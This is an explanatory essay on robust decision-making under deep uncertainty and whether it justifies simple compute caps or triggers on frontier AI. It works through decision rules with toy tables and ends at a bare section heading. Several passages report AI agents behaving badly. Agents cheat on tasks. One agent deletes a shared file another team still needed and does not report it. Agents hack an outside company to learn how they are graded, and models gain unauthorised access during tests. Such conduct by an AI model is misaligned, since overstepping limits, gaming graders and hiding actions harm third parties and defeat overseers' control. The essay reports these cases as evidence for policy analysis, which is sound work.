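# Robust decision-making under deep uncertainty as a rationale for simple limits on frontier AI

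## The argument from deep uncertainty to simple limits

Robust decision-making is a family of methods for choosing a policy when nobody can supply reliable probabilities. Analysts who use these methods look for a policy that holds up tolerably across many different futures, whereas conventional analysts look for the one that does best on the most likely forecast. Some writers on AI policy draw on this approach, and on related work in economics, statistics and psychology, to defend simple limits on the most advanced AI systems.

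A regulator can choose between a simple rule, such as a ban on training any model with more than a stated amount of computation, and a detailed regime. Under the detailed regime, developers test each model for dangerous abilities, independent assessors estimate the chance of a catastrophe, and developers may proceed if the estimate is low enough. If the estimates are good, the detailed regime is clearly better, because it stops the dangerous systems and allows the others. The argument for the simple rule starts from doubt about those estimates.

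Regulators may face this choice soon. In November 2026, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *How to pace the US frontier*, published the same year by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives more detail on how limits could work, starting with the simplest rule and ending with the most elaborate. The simplest is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, which the government could enforce by making companies spend all their computing power on serving customers. The next is to fix how companies divide their computing power, for example at least 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research that the company must publish. Another proposal would let companies automate AI research only with models that finished training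 at least nine months earlier. The most elaborate is a ceiling on risk, such as a less than 1% chance of existential catastrophe a month, estimated by third-party assessors.

The group thinks the risk ceiling would be the best regime if governments ran it well. It also concedes that the assessments are subjective, that companies would pressure the assessors, and that a hostile government could use the scheme against a firm it disliked, whereas a rule about shares of computing power applies equally to every frontier company. The ceiling also requires numerical risk estimates. To illustrate it, the group supposes a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover if development runs at full speed and about 40% under the regime, though it says it is highly uncertain about how fast AI will advance and how hard AI will be to make safe.

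### The terms of the decision

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Such models cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to produce, and according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, five to ten US firms make them. A statute needs a criterion a court can check, so the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) whose training took more than 10^26 operations.

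That count of operations is the model's training compute. Heim and Koessler (2024) stress in *Training Compute Thresholds* that it is a total, not a speed. One Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI data centres, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations when running at full speed for a week. At that rate, reaching California's threshold would take roughly 10,000 such chips a year. Regulators like training compute as a proxy for danger because a developer can estimate it before training starts and an outsider can verify it. In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who wants a hard cap on compute, describes it as a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk.

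In 1921 the economist Frank Knight drew the distinction between risk, where people know the distribution of outcomes, and uncertainty, where they do not. *Taking uncertainty seriously* (Aikman, Galesic and colleagues, 2021) recounts two of his examples of risk: dice, whose odds anyone can work out beforehand, and bottles bursting in a champagne factory, whose odds the owner can learn by sampling. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) adds a middle case he calls bounded uncertainty, in which regulators can say only that a probability lies within a range, such as 10% to 20%.

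The DMDU Society, the professional association for this field, defines deep uncertainty as a situation in which the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the model that connects actions to consequences, the probabilities to put into that model, or how much each consequence matters. Disagreement alone can therefore be enough. Every expert at a hearing may have a number for the chance of an AI catastrophe, but the regulator still faces deep uncertainty if the numbers conflict and nobody can show which to trust. The parties may also disagree about values. One official would give up a decade of faster medical research to avoid a small chance of human extinction, another would not, and no measurement will settle their disagreement.

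A blunt limit depends only on one or a few easily checked quantities, while a detailed rule's requirements depend on many facts, such as test results, intended uses and safeguards. Both produce false positives, which stop or burden systems that would have been harmless, and false negatives, which let harmful systems through. Raising or lowering a blunt limit reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Heim and Koessler note that a low compute threshold may catch too much and a high one too little. A detailed rule uses more information, so it could in principle reduce both errors at once, but only if that information is good.

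### Simple or strict, cap or trigger

People debating such rules often treat a simple rule as if it were strict, and any numerical threshold as if it were a ban.

A rule's simplicity depends on how many facts it takes into account, and its stringency on how much it restrains. Two proposed ceilings on computation show the difference. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would prohibit training above 10^24 operations. The cap in *Keep the Future Human* starts at 10^27. The rules have nearly the same form, but the second allows a thousand times as much computation. Some models already exceed the lower ceiling. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used about 4 × 10^24 operations.

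A detailed regime can also be severe. The AI Futures Project notes that American aviation regulators tolerate at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour, and admits that even its own figure of 1% a month might be extremely difficult to meet. A risk ceiling close to the aviation figure would probably halt frontier development altogether, however detailed the rest of the regime was. So evidence that simple rules work well does not establish how strict a limit should be, and a complaint that a limit is too strict is no reason to make it more complicated.

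A cap forbids going beyond a line, as the treaty's 10^24 does. A trigger imposes extra duties on developers who cross the line but lets them continue. California's 10^26 is a trigger. A developer above it must publish a report with each new frontier model it releases and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. If its annual revenue is above $500 million, it must also publish and follow a safety framework. The statute does not prohibit any training run. Most AI thresholds in law are triggers, including the line of 10^25 operations in the European Commission's *Article 51* page on the EU's AI Act.

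The harm from an error depends heavily on whether the regulator has chosen a trigger or a cap. If a harmless model crosses a trigger, its developer has to do some testing and paperwork, whereas a cap would prevent the model from being built at all. Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds as a first filter for deciding which models regulators should examine more closely, but they hold that compute alone should generally not determine which safeguards a developer must ultimately adopt. Their argument supports a simple trigger backed by a detailed rule, and gives little support to a cap.

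### The five premises

Set out in full, the argument from deep uncertainty to a simple limit runs as follows.

1. The uncertainty about what frontier AI will do is deep.
2. Under deep uncertainty, robust choices beat optimised ones.
3. Robust choices are simple.
4. In regulation, a simple choice means a hard limit.
5. The false positives of a hard limit are worth bearing.

If all five hold, the regulator should adopt the one-line rule.

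The claim that the uncertainty is deep draws on a body of thought from Knight and John Maynard Keynes, both writing in 1921, to the present-day study of decisions under deep uncertainty. Sunstein names AI as a possible case. The Carnegie Endowment reports considerable disagreement about how to measure frontier risks, when they will arise and how to respond. Yet much of the advocacy for limits does not use this premise. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable. This is an argument from risk, because it gives a probability that anyone who trusts it can weigh against the benefits of AI. They appeal to uncertainty when they choose where to set the limit. They write that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities, and they set their limit low because one set too high could be disastrous. This is a reason for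 a strict limit, but it leaves open whether the limit should be simple.

The preference for robust choices draws on decision theory and control engineering, which define "robust" in several exact ways. Maximin picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Minimax regret picks the option whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is the gap between what an option yields in a scenario and the best that any option could have yielded in it. Robust satisficing picks the option that is good enough in the widest range of scenarios. Robust control picks a policy that still performs well if the true model differs, within limits, from the one the planner used. These methods can recommend different things, so a regulator who appeals to robustness has to say which one they are using. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, an introduction to the field from the American research institute RAND,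 also recommends policies designed to adjust as new information comes in, and a fixed limit on computation does not adjust unless someone builds in a way to change it.

The argument that robustness favors simple rules comes from psychologists' research on heuristics, which are rules that ignore some of the available information, and from the statistical tradeoff between bias and variance. Bias is the error caused by a rule's simplifications, and variance is the error caused by accidents of the sample used to fit the rule. Simple rules tend to have more bias and less variance. *The dog and the frisbee* (Haldane and Madouros, 2012) applied this reasoning to bank regulation, and Aikman and colleagues later did the same.

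However, the meaning of "robust" shifts during the argument. Decision theorists call an option robust if its results are tolerable across scenarios, including terrible ones, while researchers on heuristics call a rule robust if it predicts well on cases that weren't used to build it. A rule could predict well on average and still fail in the single scenario that matters most. Anyone making the argument therefore needs to give a reason to think that the two properties go together for AI.

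The step from simple rules to hard limits relies on work by economists who study the design of regulation. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) models a regulator who does not know what a developer will learn about a new technology's harms and benefits, or how quickly, and who wants the rule with the best guaranteed outcome whatever the developer learns. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) takes up a related problem for limits that change over time. The argument needs this kind of work because someone could accept the case for simple rules and still prefer a flat tax on each unit of computation, or a trigger, either of which is as easy to write down as a cap.

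Whether the false positives are acceptable is a question for the philosophy of precaution, especially Stephen Gardiner's reconstruction of the precautionary principle from John Rawls's account of maximin. As Sunstein explains, Rawls thought a worst-case rule most fitting when the chooser cares little about the gains given up by following it. With AI, much of the disagreement is about how large those gains are. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would forgo beneficial capabilities and impose costs on industry and financial markets, but they judge it worthwhile. Sunstein warns that eliminating the worst case can also eliminate large benefits, even "miracles", and can create uncertain risks of its own.

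The premises can fail separately, and each failure supports a different policy. If the probabilities turn out to be usable, the regulator can return to ordinary cost-benefit analysis. A regulator who accepts that simple rules are best, but not that hard limits are the best simple rules, might choose a trigger or a tax. If the only weak premise is that stopping harmless systems does little harm, a much higher cap may still be right.

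### The order of the steps

Someone deciding on a blunt limit, or judging another person's case for one, has to:

1. Decide whether the uncertainty is deep, or whether usable probabilities or bounds exist.
2. Choose a decision rule: worst case, regret or good enough.
3. Work out whether planning for the worst model calls for more restraint or less.
4. Test whether a simple rule would make fewer errors than a detailed one, using the record of bank capital rules as well as theory.
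5. Choose between a hard cap, a tax and detailed rules, with or without a trigger.
6. Choose what to measure and where to draw the line.
7. Count the cost of stopping harmless systems, and set it against the harm that the limit would prevent.

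## Deciding whether the uncertainty is deep

A regulator has to judge whether the uncertainty is deep one question at a time, because a case for an AI limit rests on many separate questions and the evidence on some of them is good. For example, testers can count how often an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own) cheats on an assignment, but they can't estimate the likelihood of an AI takeover by counting past cases.

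Climate scientists already work this way. In *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, the legal scholar Farber (2022) describes how the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses a standard vocabulary for the likelihoods it can quantify and applies the label "deep uncertainty" to particular outcomes, such as the collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet if warming passes 3°C.

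### Sorting the questions

Knight's two categories, risk and uncertainty, are the ends of a scale. The bounded uncertainty that Sunstein puts between them can be close to either end. A probability range of 1.99% to 2% is practically risk, and a range of 1% to 99% is close to pure uncertainty. Beyond pure uncertainty is ignorance, where nobody can even name the possible harms. Problems can move along this scale as people learn, which is a reason to wait before regulating. But waiting can also do harm, and the same lack of information that makes waiting attractive makes that harm hard to calculate.

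A regulator needs only three classes to sort the questions an AI limit raises: questions with usable frequency data, questions with contested probabilities, and questions with no agreed model.

1. Split the case for the limit into narrow questions, each about a stated event, period and set of systems.
2. Ask whether the event has happened often enough to count, in conditions like those the rule will govern. If so, there is a usable frequency.
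3. If not, ask whether informed people agree on how the event would come about and differ only over the numbers. If so, the probability is contested, and the regulator should write down the range.
4. If they disagree about how it would come about, or cannot list the outcomes, there is no agreed model.
5. For each contested probability, check whether the decision about the limit would change anywhere within the range.

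Disagreement about probabilities can also be enough to meet the definition of deep uncertainty. But if every credible estimate leads to the same decision, the regulator can ignore the disagreement.

### Frequencies and the conditions behind them

Safety tests give usable frequencies for cheating by agents. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security startup launched in December 2026, reports cheating scores for 20 models. The company runs each model through 25 scenarios and averages the share of runs in which it cheated. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports scores from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one example, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

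A buyer or a regulator can learn something real about the two models from a gap that wide, but each score is an average over 25 scenarios that Gray Swan chose. A model that cheated in 20% of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24 would also score 0.8%.

Cheating rates also shift with the setting. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six frontier models. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Agents that rarely cheated when alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. A company that runs agents in teams would learn little from a rate measured on single agents.

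Measured rates of cheating also depend on which runs are counted. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) compares audits of cheating on cybersecurity tests. One found cheating in 0.3% of all logs, and another in 3.4% of successful runs. Kouremetis's own audit of 22 models found it in 37.1% of successful runs. Increasingly severe warnings not to cheat cut the models' propensity to cheat from 33% to 8.5%.

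Small samples add another source of error. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which the model Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs (21%), affecting real people and organisations. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 11% to 35%. The testers had also given the model internet access and switched off its cyber safeguards, so the figure is a poor guide to how the released product would behave.

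None of these rates is a probability of catastrophe. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the view that cheating on minor tasks is a sign of worse trouble where more is at stake. Such cheating may well indicate greater danger, but this view gives no estimate of how much greater. To estimate the probability of catastrophe from a cheating rate, an analyst would also need to know how often agents will control something that could do enormous damage, how often they would cheat in a dangerous way there, and how often people would fail to stop them in time. Two analysts who accept the 0.8% rate could reach probabilities that differ by a factor of a thousand.

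### Estimates of catastrophe

Experts' estimates of catastrophic risk are far apart, partly because the experts are answering different questions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute says in *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) that the expected outcome is human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods. The AI Futures Project's 75% is also conditional, but on development at full speed, and it is the probability of takeover. Bensinger and colleagues also quote Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field, as giving a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years and, in April 2024, a risk above 50% with no period attached. Before treating such numbers as a range, the regulator has to check that they refer to the same event, period and policy.

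Some of the disagreement would remain after that exercise, because people also disagree about the mechanism. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents got onto the internet during an evaluation and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find out how they were being graded. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) report in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that the AI safety community has largely read such incidents as a crisis for alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. On that view, alignment will get harder as agents learn to reason covertly. Kapoor and Narayanan look for a middle ground between this view and that of cybersecurity specialists. The parties agree on much of what happened but draw different lessons about future systems.

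Good behaviour by today's models doesn't settle the matter either. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, the Anthropic researcher evhub (2025) considers most current language models pretty well aligned but remains very worried about later ones. So there is still no agreed way to model the chance of a catastrophe from future, much more capable systems.

The risk from a company's existing models is easier to study, and its probabilities are merely contested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) expresses likelihoods in words, and concludes that the company's models are "very unlikely" to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has failed to notice. Of the four lines of evidence for this, two support "unlikely" and two only "somewhat unlikely". Combining them to reach "very unlikely" requires a judgement that they are at least partly independent of one another.

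Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July 2026. But they based this mainly on the limits of the models' abilities, and much less on the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. This matters for a limit on future models because, if weak capabilities are the main reason the risk is low, there is less reason to expect it to stay low as capabilities grow.

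More access to data does not necessarily produce agreement. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw extensive non-public data on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

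### The Bayesian objection

Many economists would reject this exercise. Milton Friedman, following the statistician Leonard Savage, rejected the distinction between risk and uncertainty because we can treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event, and we can infer those probabilities from their choices. In deciding whether to ban large training runs, a regulator acts as if the chance of disaster is either above or below some level. On this view, officials who decline to state a probability still use one but hide it from scrutiny.

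Sunstein replies that a choice can reveal a belief without giving anyone a reason to trust that belief. An observer could work out probabilities from the decisions his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, but the dogs can still face real uncertainty. He borrows another example from the philosopher Jon Elster, in which a political scientist could produce a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would act on it. Sunstein asks on what basis a Bayesian could choose between 10%, 20%, 40% and 60% for the chance that AI does horrific harm within 50 years. He also rejects the old advice to treat all possibilities as equally likely when nothing is known, because ignorance doesn't justify equal probabilities any more than unequal ones.

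In one experiment, one urn holds half red and half blue balls, and another holds the two colours in unknown proportions. Farber notes that most people prefer to bet on the known urn whichever colour they are betting on, and no single probability of drawing red from the other urn can justify that preference for both colours. The preference is irrational under standard theory, but Farber thinks it can be sensible outside the laboratory, because having two models with completely different implications suggests that we don't understand the process, and both models may be wrong.

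A Bayesian can answer that one should then give some probability to "neither model", and Sunstein concedes that pure uncertainty is rare. Regulators can often give at least a range, and in such cases he recommends breakeven analysis. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits lie between $150 million and $5 billion, the regulator should adopt it even without knowing where in that range the benefits fall. The method fails when both costs and benefits could be anything from zero to $900 billion.

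The same test works for an AI limit. Suppose a catastrophe would be 50 times as bad as losing everything the limit would prevent people from building. On expected value, the limit is worth having if it reduces the probability of catastrophe by more than two percentage points. If it would halve the risk, someone who puts the risk at 10% without the limit should support it, and so should someone who puts it at 50%, so their disagreement doesn't affect the decision. Someone who puts it at 1% should oppose the limit, and if that estimate is also credible, the regulator's decision depends on which estimate it uses.

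The Bayesian objection challenges the argument that regulators need a special robust rule because no probabilities are available. Strict limits can still be defended with an argument from risk like that of Scher and colleagues, so the objection is less damaging to them than it first appears.

### Listing the catastrophes first

Bayesians and their critics both need a list of events to which probabilities might apply. Drug regulators mostly have one. They may not know how often a new drug will damage the liver, but they know what liver damage is and how harmful it is. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI regulators lack such a list and proposes a way to build one. It divides catastrophes into those people have observed, those people have imagined, and those nobody has thought of. The aim is to move events from the unimagined group to the imagined one before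 they happen.

They base their approach on a terrorism insurance exercise in which the US Treasury sends insurers a detailed story about a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta, and asks what they would lose. For AI, an agency would write a similarly detailed story, such as one about a terrorist who uses an AI model to design a nerve agent and spreads it on the New York subway. A separate community of underwriters would estimate its probability and cost. The agency would combine these estimates with those for real events, publish the result and start on another story.

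Carpenter and colleagues also calculate how much a regulator who skips this would underestimate expected losses. If a type of catastrophe occurs at a rate of λ per year with an average loss of ξ, the expected yearly loss is λξ. An analyst who would notice only a fraction π of that loss without help underestimates it by (1 − π)λξ. For a $500 billion event once a century and a π of 0.2, the expected loss is $5 billion a year, and the analyst misses $4 billion of it.

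This result depends on the underwriters' errors averaging out to zero, which nobody can check for events that have never happened. If the underwriters all err in the same direction, each new story adds to the bias. Carpenter and colleagues recognise that overanxious estimates could lead a regulator to ban something harmless, and they keep the storytellers apart from the underwriters so that someone approaches each story sceptically. They also warn against adopting the most restrictive response merely because someone has imagined the end of the world. The procedure is useful because it can turn ignorance into contested probabilities, but it produces no frequencies, and some catastrophes will stay off the list.

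### Robust Decision Making

Once analysts have a list of futures, they can test policies against it without deciding how likely each future is. The best-known method is Robust Decision Making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND. As Farber explains it, analysts choose a set of candidate policies and use a computer model to estimate how each performs in many futures, from a few hundred to hundreds of thousands, each with its own plausible assumptions. Then they search the results for the conditions under which a policy fails, redesign it to cope with them, and repeat the analysis. Decision-makers end up with policies that do well across many futures and a description of the futures in which those policies still fail.

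As a toy example for AI, suppose there is a fixed cap of 10^26 operations. Suppose also that a model becomes dangerous at either 10^27 or 10^29 operations with today's methods, and that better methods reduce this requirement every year. The cap stops working once a developer can build the dangerous model without exceeding it.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Years until the cap fails, if danger now starts at 10^27 | Years until the cap fails, if danger now starts at 10^29 |
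|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 5.7 | 17.0 |
| 3-fold | 2.1 | 6.3 |
| 10-fold | 1.0 | 3.0 |

If the rule has to last five years, the cap fails when methods improve quickly, especially if the danger starts close to the cap. An analyst might respond by lowering the cap threefold every year. That fixes the middle row but creates a new failure. If methods improve slowly and danger starts at 10^29, after five years the cap forbids models more than 30,000 times smaller than the dangerous one. The next revision might tie the cap to the measured rate of improvement, so that it falls only as fast as necessary.

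The method often leads to adaptive strategies like this last one, which need not be simple. Here, someone would have to measure the improvement every year, and developers would dispute the measurement. So robustness in this sense doesn't generally support the premise that robust choices are simple.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) recommends Robust Decision Making for frontier AI, arguing that policies built on contested forecasts end in gridlock or overconfidence. It proposes a public registry where developers, cloud providers and government agencies would file plans for responding to set scenarios. The registry would supply useful material for a full study but would not itself be one. It is unclear whether anyone has applied the whole procedure to AI limits. Anyone who cites the method in support of a cap should be able to show which alternatives they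 tested, in which futures, and where the cap failed.

### Putting questions in the wrong class

A common mistake is to call something unknowable when people could measure it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. To look for more, the company scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found no others as severe. An earlier, narrower search had missed one of the four, so such counts can be wrong, but outsiders can check and correct them. When an advocate claims deep uncertainty about a question that a few weeks of testing could answer, the regulator should ask for the tests.

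The opposite mistake is to treat a number as a frequency when it isn't one. If none of those 481 million transcripts contained a catastrophe, a standard statistical rule would put the chance of a catastrophe in any given transcript below about one in 160 million, with 95% confidence. But the rule assumes that future cases resemble the sample, and the sample comes from existing models, mostly in settings where they could do little harm.

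The output of a single model can be misread in the same way. The 35-point cut in takeover risk that the AI Futures Project assumes for its regime is a judgement about an untried policy. The fixed cap fails within five years in three of the six futures in the table above, but that does not make its chance of failure 50%. An analyst could raise the share to five in eight by adding a row for a 20-fold yearly fall, without learning anything new about AI.

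## Choosing a decision rule: worst case, regret or good enough

After sorting the questions, a regulator will probably still face at least one without a usable probability, such as whether it is safe to keep training larger models. Decision theorists have several rules for such cases. Some favour a blunt limit and others don't, and the same rule can give a different answer when the list of options or scenarios changes.

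The invented numbers below show how this happens. The regulator can leave developers alone, cap their training compute or impose detailed rules. Scaling (training ever larger models) turns out to be either safe or dangerous. Gains and losses are measured in the same units, and zero means no change from today.

| Option | Scaling is safe | Scaling is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100 | −500 |
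| Cap | 20 | 0 |
| Detailed rules | 80 | −70 |

Without a limit, people get either the full benefit of scaling or the full catastrophe. The cap gives up four-fifths of the benefit and prevents all of the harm. Detailed rules keep most of the benefit, but testers miss some dangerous systems, so 14% of the harm still occurs.

Decision theorists agree, as Manski explains in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), that the regulator should first discard any option if another does at least as well in every scenario and better in at least one. All three options here pass this test, but the cap passes only because the table assumes that it works. If developers could build the dangerous model without exceeding the cap, the cap would score 20 and −500, which is worse than detailed rules in both columns. The regulator could then drop it without having to choose a decision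 rule.

### Four rules and their answers

Let w(c, s) stand for the value of option c in scenario s. Maximin, the worst-case rule that the statistician Abraham Wald studied in a 1950 book, is then:

max over c of [ min over s of w(c, s) ]

The lowest values are −500 for no limit, 0 for the cap and −70 for detailed rules, so a regulator using maximin picks the cap.

Leonard Savage reviewed Wald's book in 1951 and, as Dominitz and Manski recount in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), criticised the pessimism of looking only at worst cases. He proposed minimax regret instead, under which the regulator minimises the largest shortfall from the best available option, d, in each scenario:

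min over c of [ max over s of ( max over d of w(d, s) − w(c, s) ) ]

| Option | Regret if safe | Regret if dangerous | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| Cap | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Detailed rules | 20 | 70 | 70 |

This regulator picks detailed rules. The cap's 80 is the loss from a false positive and the detailed rules' 70 is the loss from false negatives, so the method measures both errors on the same scale. Manski sees this as a major advantage over the statistical tests doctors conventionally use to choose treatments, which treat the two kinds of error differently and ignore the size of the loss from each. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) makes the same point about regret and calls maximin "intentionally ultra-conservative".

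The result is close, though. If detailed rules lost more than 80 in a catastrophe, their largest regret would exceed the cap's and the regulator would pick the cap. For example, if detailed rules always let through 14% of the harm, they lose 70 when the catastrophe is scored as a loss of 500 but 84 when it is scored as a loss of 600, so the regulator switches to the cap.

Maxmin expected utility, which the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler put on a formal footing in 1989, suits a regulator who has a range of probabilities. It uses a set P of probability distributions and judges each option by its lowest expected value across the set:

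max over c of [ min over p in P of E_p w(c, s) ]

If p is the probability that scaling is dangerous, the expected values are 100 − 600p for no limit, 20 − 20p for the cap and 80 − 150p for detailed rules. All three fall as p rises, so only the top of the range matters. A regulator whose highest credible estimate is below about 4% picks no limit, one whose highest is between 4% and 46% picks detailed rules, and one above 46% picks the cap. A range of 1% to 20% therefore leads to detailed rules, and a range of 10% to 60% leads to the cap. If the range runs from 0% to 100%, this method is the same as maximin. Robust control uses similar worst-case reasoning, but only across models close to the planner's own.

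*Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2012) explains that Gilboa and Schmeidler had to weaken the independence axiom of standard decision theory. This axiom requires that someone who prefers A to B still prefers A when each is mixed with the same third gamble. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third gamble pays the same in every scenario. The urn with unknown proportions of red and blue balls shows why someone might accept the weaker version. A person may not care whether they bet on red or blue, but still prefer to choose the colour by tossing a coin, because then the chance of winning is one-half whatever is in the urn.

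A related rule, α-maxmin, lets the regulator decide how pessimistic to be. *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (2026) gives the formula as α times an option's lowest expected value plus (1 − α) times its highest. When α is 1, this is Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule. Farber considers maximin too blunt when precaution is very expensive, and recommends α-maxmin to regulators partly because officials and the public can follow it. Regulators have to state the best and worst plausible outcomes and how much weight the worst should get. In the example, a regulator who knows nothing about the probabilities scores the option of no limit at 100 − 600α, the cap at 20 − 20α and detailed rules at 80 − 150α, and so picks the cap if α is above 46%. These are the earlier expressions with α in place of p, and a Bayesian could fairly say that α is a probability under another name.

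Under robust satisficing, the regulator sets a minimum acceptable result, T, and chooses the option c that maximises μ(S_c). Here S_c is the set of scenarios s in which w(c, s) is at least T, and μ measures the size of that set. If T is −50, only the cap is acceptable in both scenarios. If T is −100, the cap and detailed rules tie. If T is 50, the cap fails in both scenarios and each of the other two options succeeds in one.

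So the result depends largely on T, and the literature gives little guidance on setting it. Mengesha describes robustness in AI governance as whether policies and institutions still function when assumptions fail, which leaves open how well they have to function. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, wants robust solutions to come out of public deliberation supported by analysis, where the participants would presumably have to set T.

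### An option nobody wants

Suppose the legislature has ruled out leaving developers alone, so the regulator deletes that row of the table. The best available result in the safe scenario is now 80. The cap's largest regret falls from 80 to 60, while the largest regret for detailed rules stays at 70. A regulator who minimises regret therefore switches to the cap, although neither of the remaining options has changed.

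Minimax regret violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that removing an option nobody would have chosen should not affect the choice among the rest. According to *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022), theorists have recognised this weakness since Savage's original paper. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) gives an example in which a player who minimises regret is indifferent among three of her four moves. When one of the three becomes unavailable, she prefers one of the other two. This can't happen under maximin or maxmin expected utility, because each option's score depends only on its own outcomes.

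An advocate who adds an option can change the choice among the existing ones only if the new option is strictly the best in some scenario. This condition is one of the axioms that the economist Jörg Stoye used to characterise minimax regret, and *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) calls it the independence of never strictly optimal alternatives. "No limit" matters because it is the best option if scaling is safe. A company could go further and propose a subsidised race to scale, worth 200 if safe and −2,000 if dangerous. Nobody would adopt it, but it would raise the cap's largest regret to 180 and that of detailed rules to 120, widening the gap between them from 10 to 60.

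Anyone who presents a regret analysis should therefore justify the list of options. The sensible test is whether the regulator could adopt each one. If "no limit" is legally and politically possible, the comparison should include the 100 it would yield in the safe scenario, because people might lose that benefit.

With two options and two scenarios, as when only the cap and detailed rules are left, minimax regret always leads to the same choice as giving each scenario a probability of 50%. At those odds the cap is worth 10 and detailed rules 5, so both methods favor the cap. *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) derives a similar equivalence for a choice between an existing policy and an uncertain new one. A regulator who shares Sunstein's objection to equal probabilities therefore needs some other reason to accept minimax regret here.

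### A disaster caused by restraint

The example so far assumes that the worst a cap can do is forgo benefits. A critic might add a scenario in which the cap leads to disaster, perhaps because a hostile state ignores it and gains a decisive lead, or a pandemic breaks out that more capable AI could have stopped. Suppose the values in this scenario are −50 with no limit, −600 with the cap and −100 with detailed rules.

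The lowest values are now −500, −600 and −100, so maximin favours detailed rules and ranks the cap last. The largest regrets are 500, 550 and 70, so minimax regret also favours detailed rules. The critic did not have to show that the new scenario is likely, because neither decision rule depends on likelihood.

An advocate of the cap could respond with an even worse scenario under detailed rules, and the exchange could go on indefinitely. Dominitz and Manski stress that changing the list of scenarios alone can markedly change the choice. They warn against shortening the list because of beliefs that lack a credible foundation, and against lengthening it by ignoring credible information. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, who defends maximin for some environmental decisions, likewise restricts it to realistic threats. But Sunstein points out that dismissing an outcome as unrealistic already involves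 a judgement about its probability. A regulator using maximin has to make such judgements when drawing up the list, and should publish them.

Climate researchers build the list in a more disciplined way. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) uses 100 versions of a climate-economy model with different structures to calculate how much each candidate policy would lose, under each version, compared with the best policy for that version. It then selects the policy with the smallest maximum regret and, as an alternative, the one with the smallest average regret. Allowing for uncertainty about the model favoured faster cuts in emissions, so minimax regret can support strict policies. But AI regulators have no agreed equivalent of the models used to calculate these losses.

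### Benefits forgone, and when maximin is defensible

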